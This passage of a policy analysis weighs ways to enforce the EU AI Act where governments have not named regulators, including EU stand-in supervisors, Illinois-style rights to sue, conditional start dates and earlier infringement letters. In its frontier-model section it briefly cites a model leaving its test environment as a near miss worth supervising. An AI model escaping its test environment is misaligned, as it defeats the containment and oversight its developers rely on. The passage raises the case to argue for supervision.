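A fallback supervisor would act only where a government has not named its own, and only until it does. The AI Omnibus includes a small version of this idea, an 18-month stopgap for certifiers, but nothing similar exists for market surveillance.

Poland's temporary coordinator under the Digital Services Act had too few tasks to be of much use. A temporary authority therefore needs the same powers as the permanent one, and it is safest to set out those powers in EU law.

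A stand-in regulator might be unable to impose fines, as Slovenia's authority found under the GDPR, but it could still take complaints, issue warnings and order some changes.

EU financial law offers a model for letting an EU body stand in for a national one. Under Article 17 of the regulation that created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the Commission can issue a formal opinion to a national supervisor that breaches EU law. If the supervisor still does not comply, ESMA may in some cases issue a decision directly to the financial company. This works only where the rule applies directly to the company, as the bans in the AI Act do. By analogy, the AI Office could supervise employers and small AI providers in any country that has not notified an authority.

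The legal obstacles look manageable. The AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the single market. In 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that article as a basis for ESMA's emergency powers over short selling, partly because the law set clear limits on them. The EU must also show that member states cannot enforce the rules well enough themselves, which is fairly easy when a government still has not named a regulator a year after the deadline. The legislator would have to write penalty rules for these cases, as it did in the Omnibus for the systems whose supervision it moved to the AI Office.

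Staffing is a bigger problem. The Commission estimated that its proposal would require 53 full-time staff at EU level to supervise those systems and run a sandbox. Supervising every employer in several countries would take many more people, including some who speak Bulgarian or Estonian.

If the Commission stood in for missing national regulators at the EU's expense, it would reward governments for being late. The EU could reduce that reward by charging them for the work. Some governments might also appoint a regulator quickly to avoid having the Commission inspect their ministries, but this is a guess, because none has faced that choice under the AI Act.

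### Letting people and competitors sue

An explicit right to sue would remove some of the doubt over who can already enforce the AI Act in court. The best-known example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. The Illinois law created no regulator, but anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 for a negligent breach or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees.

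Hardly anyone sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law in its first seven years. Class actions then combined many small claims, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature. The law's fixed damages mattered because most people could not have shown a financial loss, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed that they did not need to. An employee whose boss scores her emotions would have the same difficulty, so a right to compensation only for proven loss would help her much less than fixed damages.

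The same case law shows that private enforcement can lead to excessive liability. In 2023 the court held that a company could violate the law again with every scan, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated it might owe more than $17 billion for scanning employees' fingerprints. Illinois changed the law the following year so that each person can recover only once, whereas a regulator could have chosen a proportionate fine from the start.

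Lawsuits also depend on somebody discovering the breach, which is easier with a fingerprint scanner than with hiring software. Businesses strongly resist laws that let private parties sue. Colorado's new law creates no private right to sue, although people can still bring discrimination claims over automated decisions under other state laws.

A right to sue costs governments almost nothing, which makes it attractive as a backup. But a government that is late in setting up a regulator could point to the courts as a reason not to hurry.

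### Conditional starts and earlier pressure

A law could take effect only once all governments have appointed their enforcement authorities. This would prevent the gap, but the slowest governments would delay protection for everyone else.

The EU has tried something similar with its Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU travellers at the borders of 29 countries. Under the original regulation, the Commission could set a start date only after the participating states had declared themselves ready. It planned to start in November 2024, but France, Germany and the Netherlands were not ready, so no country could start. The EU then changed the law to allow a gradual launch, which began in October 2025.

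Starting the duties country by country would avoid the veto but damage the single market. An employer in one state could lawfully use software that its competitor across the border had to switch off. A government that disliked a ban could also suspend it by doing nothing.

Pressing governments sooner puts the burden on those responsible for the delay. Without any new law, the Commission could send its first letters about a regulation as promptly as it does for directives. Such letters seem to have helped under the Data Governance Act, though they will not create an authority immediately.

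The legislator could also use a short directive, adopted alongside the regulation, to require states to name an authority and set penalties. The Commission could then ask for a fine in its first court case against a state that failed to do so. But the threat of a fine did not make states adopt their cybersecurity laws on time, so the earlier letters would probably help more.

### How the designs compare

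| Design | Example | Does the duty go unenforced? | Who bears most of the cost? | Does it reward late governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the duty | AI Omnibus, Colorado | There is no duty yet | People the duty would protect; companies that prepared early | Yes |
| Hold back fines | South Korea | Mostly, except in serious cases | People affected by ordinary breaches | Somewhat |
| Use an existing enforcer | Colorado, California | Not in law, but possibly in practice | The enforcer, whose other work may suffer | No, since the law names the enforcer |
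| Name a stand-in | AI Omnibus, for certifiers only | Less, if the stand-in has full powers and staff | The EU or the stand-in, unless the state pays | Yes, if the help is free |
| Give a right to sue | Illinois | Yes, for breaches nobody can see | Claimants and companies | Slightly |
| Make appointment a condition | Entry/Exit System | There is no duty until states are ready | People the duty would protect; punctual states | Yes |
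| Press governments earlier | Letters about EU directives | Yes, until the state complies | Late governments | No |

For ordinary uses of AI, the best combination seems to be an existing enforcer backed by a right to sue. It doesn't require a second law to name a regulator, and each part makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. In the EU, sending letters earlier would also help and would take little effort.

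### What suits frontier models

Postponing the duty until a regulator exists is least suitable for frontier models, because developers release new ones every few months and a serious incident can happen during a test. A right to sue is also a poor substitute for supervision of these models, since outsiders rarely know how developers test or secure them, and compensation comes only after the harm.

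The law should name one supervisor, let it demand documents and inspect models from the day the duties apply, and delay only the fines. The EU named one supervisor, the AI Office, but delayed all of its powers together.

South Korea's exception for serious cases comes closer, but its threshold is too high for this purpose. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody and, as far as is known, caused no national-scale damage, so the ministry would probably not have acted on it under the reported Korean policy. A threshold for frontier models would have to include near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment.

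California put its attorney general in charge of enforcement, but that doesn't settle who can evaluate a model. A prosecutor's office would probably need help from a technical body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Such a body takes time to build, so its funding has to start well before the duties take effect.

The EU-level stand-in would be most useful for products that other companies build on frontier models, because the AI Office already supervises those models and could compare complaints about products that share one. The office could begin with complaints from countries that have no authority, which would take far fewer people than supervising every employer there.
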